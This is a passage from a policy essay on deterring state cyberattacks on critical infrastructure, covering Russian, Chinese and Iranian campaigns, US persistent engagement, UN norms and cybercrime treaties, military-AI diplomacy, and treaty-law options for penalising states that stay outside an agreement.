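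Sandworm went on to knock out thousands of Georgian websites in 2019. It tried to cause another blackout in Ukraine in April 2022 and succeeded that October, during a missile attack. Russia has not released a second worm on the scale of NotPetya, but sanctions may not be the reason. NotPetya also infected Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company, which gave the government a separate reason for caution.

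### Sixteen sectors off limits

In May 2021 a criminal gang based in Russia locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. At a summit in Geneva on 16 June, President Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 sectors, told him that attacks on them were off limits, and said that the United States would answer violations with its own cyber operations.

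The list was the nearest Washington has come to giving an adversary a written threshold, but it was very broad. It was the US government's standard catalogue of critical infrastructure, which includes power, water, hospitals, food, factories and "commercial facilities" such as hotels. Because the list covered most of the economy, the other side had to guess which parts the president would really fight over.

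Less than three weeks later another gang, REvil, attacked up to 1,500 businesses through software made by Kaseya. Biden called Putin, and within days the gang's websites went offline, but they came back in September. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 people it said belonged to REvil. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and the cooperation ended.

The episode mostly tested whether Putin would restrain criminals, and he did so only a little, late, and while it suited him. His own intelligence services have a more mixed record. The United States armed Ukraine for years, and Russia did not respond by causing a blackout in America. But in January 2024 a group posing as patriotic volunteers made water tanks overflow in small Texas towns, even though water was on the list. American prosecutors later alleged that the GRU had founded, funded and directed the group. The harm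 was slight, and so was the response, which began with sanctions on two of the group's members.

### Viasat

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers wiped tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's military. The damage spread across Europe, and a German manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The EU, Britain and the United States jointly blamed Russia on 10 May, eleven weeks later, which was quick compared with earlier cases.

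The accusation brought no penalty of its own, because the same governments had already frozen Russian central bank reserves over the invasion. Russia could not lose much more by attacking a satellite company. Its hackers continued, and in December 2023 they cut off service at Kyivstar, a Ukrainian telephone company with about 24 million customers. A pledge to punish computer attacks adds little deterrence once a government has accepted the losses that come with a war.

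### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, issued a formal warning about Volt Typhoon's hidden access to infrastructure. Amy McAuliffe and James Mulvenon expect historians to date the maturity of the Chinese cyber threat from that warning (*A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace*, Statecraft & Strategy, 2026). In a fuller advisory in February 2024, CISA said that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years and judged that it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis.

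War on the Rocks distinguishes Volt Typhoon, which has so far held back the effects it could cause, from Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese campaign that spied on telephone companies and took information. Yet policymakers have responded to both mostly by talking about deterrence.

The penalties have been small. The FBI took apart a network of hijacked home and office routers that Volt Typhoon had used to hide its traffic. Lawfare reported that part of the network was no longer effectively active, while another part was degraded but still running. Michael Mazarr of RAND told Lawfare that cyber operations meant to deter China face a "reveal/conceal dynamic", in which a cyber weapon loses its value once it is revealed.

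There is also little sign that Beijing has given up its access. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* describes Chinese penetration of American energy, transport and water systems as deep and continuing, and says that after two years the United States still cannot be confident it has removed Salt Typhoon.

According to an analysis by the security company SentinelOne, quoted by Lawfare, Chinese strategists believe that attacking civilian infrastructure would persuade Americans to stay out of a war. They also consider it a cheaper way to deter a stronger opponent than China's other options, nuclear and space weapons. If that is right, access to that infrastructure is worth nearly as much to Beijing as avoiding a military defeat, and sanctions on a few firms cannot outweigh it.

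Threats of punishment that fail to stop a state from keeping access to another's infrastructure might still deter it from using that access to attack. Nobody knows whether China has not shut down the American grid because it fears the response or because it has had no war in which to do so.

### The water attacks of 2026

In late July 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, hackers attacked the control equipment of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to state officials cited in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026). By early August, at least twelve states had reported possible intrusions at water and sewage utilities. *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (ABC News, 2026) found no widespread disruption of supply or treatment. However, *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal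 and Ferren, 2026) notes that operators in several states reportedly lost both control of their equipment and water pressure.

One newspaper reported that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days in August. That would be more serious than the Minnesota attacks, but it is less well supported, since state officials have vouched for the reports from Minnesota. CISA warned the same month that hackers were using an AI-written script against the small computers that run pumps and valves. This is an early sign of AI being used to attack the machinery itself, where the evidence has been weakest, though a script can do far less than an agent that plans a blackout.

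It took longer to identify who attacked US water systems than to count the victims. In early August, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* quoted officials who suspected Iran-backed hackers. On 18 August, Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, called the attacks Iranian and said they had been months in the making. Two days later, Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems*, still described the link as suspected, as did Segal in mid-September.

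The case is nearly worthless as a test of deterrence because the United States was already bombing Iran, so Tehran had little further punishment to fear from attacking water companies. Hackers linked to Iran reportedly went on to attack electricity and telecommunications networks in September.

### Two readings of the record

Ferren, who helped write the Biden administration's cyber strategy, thinks the American threats have failed. In *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, he says that China has respected neither of the two red lines Washington drew for it, one on intellectual property in 2015 and a more recent one on hidden access to civilian infrastructure. Changing China's conduct would take sanctions, export controls or loss of market access, and he sees little evidence that American leaders will accept the consequences of using these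 in response to a break-in. Charges and sanctions against front companies do Beijing no significant harm.

He extended the argument with two colleagues in *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, CFR, September 2026). They conclude that American deterrence efforts have not changed China's behaviour, and that American hacking has disrupted individual campaigns without much reducing Beijing's capacity. They want a clearer view of Chinese operations, a stronger federal cyber workforce, networks that are harder to break, and higher costs for China. Those costs would include more court-approved seizures of hackers' equipment and a prepared set of sanctions, export controls and measures coordinated with allies. The prepared set is close to an agreed penalty.

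Their verdict on 2015 is a little harsh. The line did not hold permanently, but the hacking fell steeply for a time, and the line was backed by an economic threat, the kind Ferren recommends. He lists 2015 among the failures, although it is the case that best supports his remedy.

Others see more success in the same years, because no state has used computers to kill large numbers of people in a country with nuclear weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Redlines and China* argues that the United States already deters the worst attacks by promising to answer an armed attack with force, but fails to deter attacks whose harm doesn't quite justify a war. Its example is that criminals have shut down American hospitals, while states have largely refrained. The exceptions include NotPetya, which disabled hospitals in Pennsylvania, and a 2024 case in which prosecutors charged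 a North Korean military hacker with holding American hospitals to ransom.

A speaker on a Lawfare podcast suggested that states do seem to treat the systems that command nuclear weapons as off limits. The speaker, who had no access to secret intelligence, saw this restraint as a habit from the Cold War and thought such habits influence operators more than threats do. If so, states are holding back without having agreed on a penalty.

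The record cannot show which of the two readings is right, mainly because the absence of a rare event is weak evidence. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty cyberattack on a nuclear power is 1% a year if threats work, and only 5% if they do nothing, because few governments want such an attack anyway. Ten years without one would have a probability of about 90% if threats work and about 60% if they don't. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should end up only 60% confident that threats work. Settling the question would take decades without an attack, and attackers' tools will change in that time.

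The failures are just as hard to interpret. In every case the penalty came late, did the target little harm, or fell on a state that was already at war. These cases show that weak penalties do not deter, but not whether closing a large state's banks within a month would. Successes go unseen, because a government that considers an attack and drops it does not announce the fact.

Healey and Jervis (2020) described an earlier form of this dispute. Optimists pointed out that no cyberattack had ever drawn an armed response, and that hacking seemed to calm crises at least as often as it escalated them. Pessimists answered that states were getting closer to causing death and major destruction outside wartime. Both claims are still true in 2026.

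### Constant disruption instead of threats

In 2018 US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, adopted persistent engagement, an approach that depends much less on threats. Its operators work continuously inside or near adversaries' networks, disabling their servers and spoiling their tools before they can use them. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest by the scholars who developed the theory, argues that computer systems change too fast for anyone to defend a fixed line, so a state is secure only while it keeps the initiative. In the formula, this approach lowers G, the attacker's gain, and leaves c unchanged. It needs no public accusation or vote among allies, although the operators still have to know whose servers they are attacking.

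Ferren accepts that punishment has worked in places. Cyber Command dismantled the Islamic State's online propaganda, hampered ransomware gangs and countered Russian interference in elections. After the 2018 congressional elections, a Lawfare commentary on one such operation noted that the risk to the vote seemed to have fallen with no apparent retaliation, but it left open whether Russia would be easier or harder to deter next time.

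He expects much less against China. To disrupt a Chinese unit, American operators need a way into its network, but China filters traffic at its border, imposes security rules on its companies and increasingly uses its own technology. Each operation also takes long preparation against a single target. China can draw on so many contractors that when the United States takes down one group's equipment, the work moves to another supplier. American seizures have occurred almost every year. They targeted a botnet in 2024, malware on more than 4,000 computers in 2025, and, in August 2026, platforms that hackers had used against NASA and the Federal Reserve, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*. Each seizure may have prevented a break-in, but the campaigns continued.

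Jason Healey and Jack Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, judge persistent engagement by the goal Cyber Command set for it, a more stable cyberspace. After eight years, they see no obvious drop in hostile activity. Commanders have reported dozens of operations to Congress, but no adversary backing down. Worse, if attacks continue, the theory's only advice is to do more of the same. The paper notes that one of the steepest recorded drops in hostile activity, China's in the 2010s, followed political pressure without any military operation.

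Attacks have risen, but they might have risen faster without Cyber Command's work, and nobody can measure that. Still, Healey argued in 2018 that the Pentagon should say in advance what success and failure would look like, and the policy is hard to defend because its supporters never did so.

They also doubt that rivals will settle into tacit rules. Some expect a pattern like tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, which won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. Tit-for-tat does badly when players misread each other. If one side mistakes a harmless probe for an attack and retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and this can continue indefinitely although neither side meant to start a conflict. As a real example, Healey and Snyder cite American intelligence's belief that Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he saw the Panama Papers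 leak and the Olympic doping scandal as American operations against Russia.

Data on rival states' cyber operations between 2000 and 2016 suggest that such spirals are uncommon. The Cato Institute found that attacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them. However, the data end before persistent engagement began.

The Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 leans further towards offence. The strategy, which has four pages of substance, calls for using "the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations" against threats before they reach American networks, and for encouraging private companies to help disrupt adversaries. In *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats That Matter Most*, Ferren shares Harding's complaint that it names no adversary, and adds that CISA had lost about a third of its staff. He also worries that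 the war with Iran would occupy the same operators who were supposed to disrupt other adversaries.

He thought more highly of an executive order released with it, which threatens trade penalties against countries that shelter cybercriminals. The order uses the economic leverage that seems to have mattered in 2015. It is doubtful that Washington would apply it to a large trading partner, because the administration paused planned sanctions on China over Salt Typhoon to protect trade talks. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) found no public American response to any of the previous year's Chinese attacks on government agencies. CNAS (2025), a think tank, asked how Washington could expect Asian allies with far less leverage to confront Beijing if Washington would not.

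On the flight home from Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters that he had said to Xi, "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about", and called the matter a double-edged sword. Segal thinks such remarks undermine any threat because they treat the two countries' hacking as equivalent. They do, however, describe persistent engagement accurately. A Chinese official who heard them would also have learned that American operations were going on regardless of what China did, so those operations gave China no reason to remove Volt Typhoon from the grid.

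## Which agreements China, Russia and the United States have joined

China, Russia and the United States, the three largest cyber powers, have all accepted a voluntary UN norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. The United States has stayed out of some texts that China and Russia support. Proposals for agreed penalties often assume that Western states follow a set of rules for cyberspace and that China and Russia stand outside it, which is only partly true. The table shows where each country stood at the start of December 2026 on nine agreements and negotiations about cyberattacks or AI.

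| Agreement | Binding? | On infrastructure | Penalties | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention on cybercrime (2001) | Yes | No special rule, but hacking any system is a crime | For criminals only | Outside | Outside | Party |
| UN norms of state behaviour (2015) | No | States should not damage it or disrupt its services | None | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
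| Paris Call (2018) | No | Supporters should prevent serious harm to it | None | Outside | Outside | Joined in 2021 |
| US-led declaration on military AI (2023) | No | Nothing specific | None | Outside | Outside | Launched it |
| REAIM summits on military AI (2023, 2024, 2026) | No | Nothing specific | None | Endorsed the 2023 text only | Endorsed none | Endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | On states that ratify it | Nothing specific, and national defence is exempt | None for attacking states | Outside | Outside | Signed in 2024, not ratified |
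| UN cybercrime convention (2025) | Once 40 states ratify it | States may punish attacks on it more severely | For criminals only | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| UN Global Mechanism (2026) | No | Discusses how to protect it | None | Takes part | Takes part | Takes part |
| Autonomous-weapons talks (2026) | No | Not their subject | None | Takes part | Takes part, resists binding rules | Takes part, resists binding rules |

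None of these texts sets a penalty for a government that attacks another country's power grid. The two cybercrime treaties come closest, because they oblige governments to prosecute hackers and help one another's investigators. But suppose Russia refused to extradite an officer accused of causing the winter blackout, on the grounds that he was a Russian citizen. The UN convention would oblige Russia, if asked, to pass the case to its own prosecutors. They would have to decide whether to charge him for carrying out their government's orders.

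### Two treaties on cybercrime

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001. Other countries can join by invitation. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June and 13 states with an open invitation. China and Russia are in neither group.

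Russia helped to prepare the convention but was the only member of the Council of Europe that never signed it, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026). Its officials objected that one article infringed Russia's sovereignty by letting investigators open data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if the person who lawfully controls the data agrees. Alexander Seger, who used to run the convention's committee, has argued that they misread the article.

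Russia then proposed a UN treaty of its own, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 after years of negotiation. China and Russia signed it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, the day it opened for signature, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. So did Britain, France, Iran and North Korea. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026 the treaty had 96 signatures but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. The three are from Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, so the treaty does not yet bind China or Russia. The United States has not signed. The treaty stays open for signature until 31 December, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*.

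Western critics distrust the treaty because of its Russian origins. Russia wanted it to cover offences such as "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities", but the final text deals mainly with hacking and fraud. Propp reports that Russia's early drafts alarmed technology companies and civil society groups, and he expects Moscow to try again in January 2027, when a UN meeting will consider negotiating an additional protocol. Russia isn't fully satisfied with the treaty either, and Meduza says that the government plans to ratify it with reservations.

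In the winter example, either treaty would help the investigators most. If the attackers had rented servers in a third country, its police could preserve the records and hand them over. But both treaties let a country refuse a request it thinks amounts to political persecution, and a government friendly to the attackers could use that exception.

### The norm that all three accept

In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including these three, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for what states do with computers. Pawlak and Géry (2024), in *Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure*, the Carnegie proposal mentioned in the first section, pick out three that concern infrastructure:

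- **Norm 13(f):** A state should not carry out or knowingly support computer operations, contrary to its obligations under international law, that intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair the public services it provides.
- **Norm 13(g):** A state should protect its own critical infrastructure.
- **Norm 13(h):** A state should help another whose critical infrastructure is under attack if asked, and should act on requests to stop attacks coming from its own territory.

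On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' report. On the same day Russian hackers caused the first of the Ukrainian blackouts.

That blackout is better evidence about the norms than the figures Pawlak and Géry cite. They judge that the norms have had a negligible effect, and mention an International Energy Agency finding that attacks on infrastructure at least doubled in most sectors between 2020 and 2022. But criminals carry out many of those attacks, and the norms apply to governments.

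Norm 13(f) covers only operations that already break international law and that deliberately damage infrastructure or impair its services. Pawlak and Géry conclude that it gives less protection than general international law. The winter blackout would plainly violate it. Volt Typhoon's hidden access to American water and power systems probably doesn't, because the group has not yet damaged or interrupted anything. Kania (2016), in *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order?*, saw the same gap in a peacetime promise not to attack infrastructure, which leaves a state free to scout a network in preparation for an attack. All three governments can therefore endorse the norm and continue pre-positioning.

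Breaking a voluntary norm is not in itself unlawful. This matters less for norm 13(f), because everything it forbids is already unlawful, and the victim can take countermeasures for the underlying breach. The norm's main use to the allies would be political. If Moscow or Beijing caused a blackout, the allies could point to a rule that both governments had accepted and had reaffirmed as recently as 2025.

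That reaffirmation came from a UN working group open to all member states, which adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The group also created the first permanent UN forum on the subject, now called the Global Mechanism, which Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, considers a major result. In its report, the group repeated that the norms are voluntary and that the UN Charter applies to states' use of computers (UN, 2025). The United States accepted the report but dissociated itself from passages on gender and development goals, according to Digital Watch, which follows internet diplomacy.

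The Global Mechanism held its first full session in July 2026, and its expert groups were due to meet from 7 to 11 December. The chair reminded delegates that all decisions need consensus, according to the UN's transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). China, Russia or the United States could therefore block any penalty aimed at itself. States have disagreed even over which outside organisations may take part. Eight objected to particular organisations, and Britain complained that this had kept out University of Exeter scholars who had helped write a handbook on the law.

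### Why China and Russia want a new treaty

China and Russia agree that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace, including its ban on the use of force, but they are much less willing to spell out how a victim may respond. Segal (2022) told a congressional commission in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* that in 2015 China, Russia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Belarus opposed an American attempt to have a UN expert group's report mention Article 51, the right of self-defence. The next expert group ended without a report in 2017, largely because its members disagreed about self-defence and countermeasures. Cuba led the public opposition, and Segal thinks China and Russia may have encouraged it privately.

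Cuba set out the objection most fully in July 2026. It said that if a cyberattack counts as equivalent to a military attack, a state can claim the right to respond with force, and no impartial body exists to establish who was responsible. China's foreign ministry made a milder version of the argument in 2021, urging prudence in applying the law on when states may use force, to avoid "turning cyberspace into a new battlefield".

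China raises a separate doubt about the law of war, which governs how armed forces fight once a conflict has begun. According to the UN transcript of a July meeting, China said that cyber conflicts make it hard to tell war from peace and civilians from combatants, and that this is even harder now that large technology companies are involved in other countries' wars. Russia told the same meeting that existing law cannot be applied automatically and in full to the digital world because of that world's special features.

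Switzerland, speaking for 33 states that included Brazil, Egypt and Mexico, answered that applying the law of war does not make war more likely, and that leaving it out gives civilians less protection. Brazil added that if acknowledging those rules legitimised cyber warfare, they would already legitimise every other kind of war. This is a good reply to the doubts about the law of war, but not to the objection to self-defence, because recognising that right does allow a victim to use force that would otherwise be unlawful. China also has a particular reason to worry about the United States, which claims a right to respond with force to any unlawful use of force, however minor.

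China and Russia would prefer a new treaty. In 2011 they and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct in which countries would promise not to use networks for aggression or to spread "information weapons". A larger group proposed a revised version in 2015. Russia has since written an outline for a UN Convention on International Information Security, which China described in July as a very good basis for discussion. Russia argues that governments interpret voluntary rules as they like, and that only a treaty would oblige them all to comply.

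Much of the Western suspicion comes from the term "information security". American officials usually use it to mean the safety of computers and networks, but Kania explains that the Chinese term implies wider control over information itself, so a treaty built on it could treat foreign news or criticism as a security threat. China and Russia also want the treaty to rest on state sovereignty. China regards sovereignty as a rule that even an intrusion with very small effects would break, whereas the United States allows some operations on other countries' networks. A treaty on Chinese terms might outlaw much of what US Cyber Command does under persistent engagement, and much Chinese hacking too.

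In the July debate, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela also called for binding rules. Iran argued that governments would not have needed a cybercrime convention if existing law were sufficient. But that convention deals with criminals, so the need for it does not show a gap in the law between states. South Korea, Israel and Ukraine thought existing law was enough. France said the strongest advocates of a new treaty were violating the law that already exists, a reference to Russia's war in Ukraine.

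Some small countries would like to postpone the question. Kiribati, a Pacific island state of 120,000 people, sent three delegates, who together handle its cybersecurity policy, incident response and legal work. Its delegate said that after three years of negotiating the cybercrime convention, the country's networks were "not one day better defended". Kiribati also told the meeting that it cannot deter or retaliate against anyone, and that international law is its only defence. Such states might more readily support a simple rule against blacking out a country than a long treaty.

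China and Russia also distrust the way Western governments assign blame. At their urging, the 2015 report says that accusations against states should be substantiated, and that an attack's having come from a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. Russia wants to go further and require evidence whenever one state accuses another. It also opposes a checklist for putting the norms into practice, fearing that some states would use it to make others report to them. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association that took part in the preparatory talks, reports that Moscow wants to improve the UN's directory of government contacts for cyber incidents, which would help in a crisis whatever happens to the treaty.

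The demand for evidence is reasonable. Indonesia, which has no quarrel with the West over hacking, also said that attribution must rest on objective technical standards and never be used as a political tool. The demand also suits Russia, which could reject as insufficient whatever evidence Western governments were willing to publish. Publishing a pledge's standard of evidence in advance would answer part of the complaint.

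### Why the United States avoids new rules

American diplomats have long argued that states should apply existing law. Before the 2017 talks, Michele Markoff, a State Department official, said that the world did not need "a continual norms machine". She wanted governments to carry out the norms they had already agreed to. This position benefits the United States because it interprets existing law as permitting a wide range of responses, including force, and a new treaty might narrow that range.

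The United States has also been slow to join texts that its allies support. It joined the Paris Call, a 2018 French initiative open to governments, companies and civil society groups, only in November 2021. It signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. The convention exempts national defence, so it would not cover a military hacking unit even if the United States ratified it.

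American support for agreements on military AI has weakened. In February 2023 the United States launched a voluntary declaration that asks governments to test military AI systems and to be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. China and Russia did not join. That same month, the United States and China were among about 60 governments that endorsed a general statement at the first REAIM summit, part of a Dutch and South Korean initiative on the responsible military use of AI. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a fuller text but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, but the United States and China did not.

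Washington's reluctance was clearest at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. France had called a meeting on AI and invited the heads of three companies. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree on common standards for testing AI and preventing its misuse. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

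Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that such worries were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He wanted allies to share in the technology's benefits. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised countries that form cliques in technology and force others to take sides. He accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and recommended open-source models, which Chinese companies publish.

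China and Russia have not consistently supported binding rules, though. Earlier that month, diplomats met in Geneva to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours cutting the text. They reportedly removed requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable and that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike. Each delegation brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other countries sent.

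In October, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a binding protocol. They submitted the proposal to a conference in Geneva on 16 to 20 November. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Løvold (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a new treaty. Løvold expected the United States and Russia to press for voluntary measures and for decisions by consensus, which would give each a veto.

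Russia asks for a treaty on cyberspace because it considers voluntary rules too weak, but it prefers voluntary rules for autonomous weapons. Most likely, each government judges a proposed rule by how much it would restrict its own forces compared with its rivals'. The United States has more to lose than Russia from limits on secret operations in foreign networks, and both are developing autonomous weapons that they expect to use. This is an inference from their conduct, since neither explains its position that way.

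### Weapons that all three want to keep

Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* reports another American objection. During the UN working group's talks, some states wanted to say that countries should use digital technology for "exclusively peaceful purposes". The United States, Canada and Australia opposed the phrase because countries already use the technology in wars and the law of war should govern that use. The phrase would hide this military use, and opposing it also protects a capability that the United States has used.

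The best-known example is Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Centrifuges are tall cylinders that spin at high speed to separate one form of uranium from another. The worm got into the industrial controllers that set their speed, and worked in stages:

1. It recorded the signals that the plant's instruments sent during normal running.
2. It raised the speed well above normal for about 15 minutes, which strained the cylinders, and then restored it.
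3. About four weeks later it slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes.
4. Throughout each attack it played the recorded signals back to the operators, so that their screens showed nothing wrong.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. The Stuxnet worm also reached some 100,000 computers around the world, but did no physical damage there because it acted only on machinery arranged like that at Natanz. Journalists citing officials reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it, which neither government has formally acknowledged. The Tallinn Manual's experts all regarded Stuxnet as a use of force, and some thought it was an armed attack.

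Stuxnet came before the 2015 norms, and the uranium plant it attacked did not provide a public service. The Caracas blackout of January 2026 is harder for Washington to reconcile with the norms. Ferren writes that Cyber Command reportedly helped to clear the way for the special forces who seized Nicolás Maduro, and that by Trump's account the operation blacked out much of the capital. It remains uncertain whether hackers caused a large part of the blackout. If they did, they impaired a public service on purpose, and the operation would fall under norm 13(f) if it was also unlawful. The administration described the raid as a law enforcement operation, but many governments and lawyers considered it a breach of the UN Charter.

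In July, China told the UN that someone had blatantly broken the taboo on cyber warfare, but it did not name a country. But Kania quotes a 2013 textbook from China's own Academy of Military Science, according to which cyber operations would target power, transport and communications systems, and cyber conflict is continuous between peacetime and wartime. Other Chinese military authors wrote that spying on a network turns into an attack at the press of a button. Ferren thinks Beijing will keep its access to American infrastructure because it is preparing to slow the movement of US forces in a war. Russia has already used such attacks in its war on Ukraine.

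Kania found some Chinese officers who were interested in limits. One, Lu Jinghua, studied how China and the United States might agree on rules for using cyber weapons, and another hoped for agreements like those on nuclear arms. Kania suggested completely banning operations against a few kinds of infrastructure, such as civilian nuclear plants, in both peace and war. An independent panel would investigate violations and approve countermeasures, which would in effect be an agreed penalty for both countries. But she was writing in 2016, before Volt Typhoon, and she doubted that diplomatic promises would achieve much unless Chinese military doctrine also changed.

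Since all three powers keep such weapons, the twelve allies would have to decide whether their pledge applied in war. If the United States were one of the twelve and they promised to punish any state that deliberately blacks out a city, reporters would ask the same day whether that included the blackout in Caracas. An exception for blackouts that accompany military operations would also excuse Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid, and China could use it during an invasion of Taiwan. The allies could avoid the question by protecting only one another, as NATO does. But the pledge would then offer nothing to countries like Kiribati, whose support would make it harder for Beijing or Moscow to dismiss it as Western.

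## What can be done about states that stay outside

The government behind the winter blackout could answer that it never signed the twelve allies' pledge, and under treaty law it would be right. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty gives an outside state neither duties nor rights without its consent. An outside state takes on a duty only by accepting it expressly in writing (Article 35), but it is presumed to accept a benefit until it objects (Article 36). The rule on benefits matters because the allies might offer a heavily sanctioned state some relief for as long as it attacked nobody. Article 37 can prevent the members of a treaty from revoking a right that they meant to be permanent, so the allies would have to state in writing what would end the relief.

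Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty's rules can still bind a state outside the treaty as customary law, meaning rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. The United States never ratified the convention, yet it treats much of it as customary law. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice could not apply the UN Charter to the United States directly, because the United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction with a reservation that excluded many disputes over multilateral treaties. The court applied customary law instead and found that the United States had broken the customary bans on force and intervention.

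A government outside the pledge therefore has no right to cause a blackout that kills forty people. China, Russia and North Korea are all bound as UN members, and customary law would forbid such an attack even if they were not. But they have not accepted the pledge's own terms, such as its three-day line, its standard of evidence and its list of penalties.

The allies can penalise a state that has not signed the pledge, because they do not need its consent to close their own banks to it, just as they do not need its consent to expel its diplomats. They could not accuse the attacker of breaking a pledge it never made, but they could accuse it of breaking the general ban on force and add that they had announced their response the summer before.

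Other treaties limit what the allies may do. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 and Russia in 2012, and WTO members must treat one another equally in trade, except when they take security measures during an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's use of that exception against Ukraine, but held that a government cannot escape review simply by declaring an emergency. A blackout that killed people should qualify as such an emergency. A pledge to cut trade with a country merely because it refused to sign would be much harder to defend.

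### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind every state without asking for its consent. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council has used that power to make general rules. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states, including those that never joined the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to keep such weapons from terrorists. The Council could in principle prohibit attacks on civilian power grids by any government and set the sanctions for violations in advance.

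The UN Security Council can impose penalties on a state outside the agreement if nine of its fifteen members vote for them and none of Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States uses its veto. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so China or Russia could veto penalties for a blackout it had caused. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, then demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, but it can only recommend penalties.

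Between 2006 and 2017, the UN Security Council imposed a series of sanctions on North Korea, eventually capping its oil imports. China and Russia vetoed a further round in May 2022, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored violations. North Korea has no veto, but for now it can rely on China's and Russia's.

### Trade measures

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of a treaty that drew in outsiders. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members and, later, exporting to them. Non-members that could prove they were meeting the limits were exempt, so the ban penalized conduct more than non-membership. In 1990 the members added a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had ratified, and use of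 the chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

The economist Scott Barrett credits the trade ban with much of this because each new member made staying out more expensive. Let V be what a government gives up by joining, T the value of its trade in the goods concerned, and s the share of that trade it does with members. It joins when

s × T > V

Suppose a government's trade is worth T = 100 to it, and staying outside the agreement is worth V = 30. If members account for 20% of its trade, the government stays out. If a few large economies join and the share reaches 35%, it joins too, and its own trade adds to what the next outsider would lose by staying out. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked partly because chemical companies had substitutes to sell and the protocol's fund lowered V for the countries that mattered most.

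A ban on attacking power grids lacks those advantages. For China, V includes the option of an attack that might delay American forces in a war over Taiwan, and no fund could replace that. Cutting trade with China would also hurt the allies more than giving up a refrigerant did. Russia has moved most of its trade to countries outside the Western sanctions since 2022, so s is already low. North Korea does well over 90% of its recorded trade with China, so only China could make this route work there.

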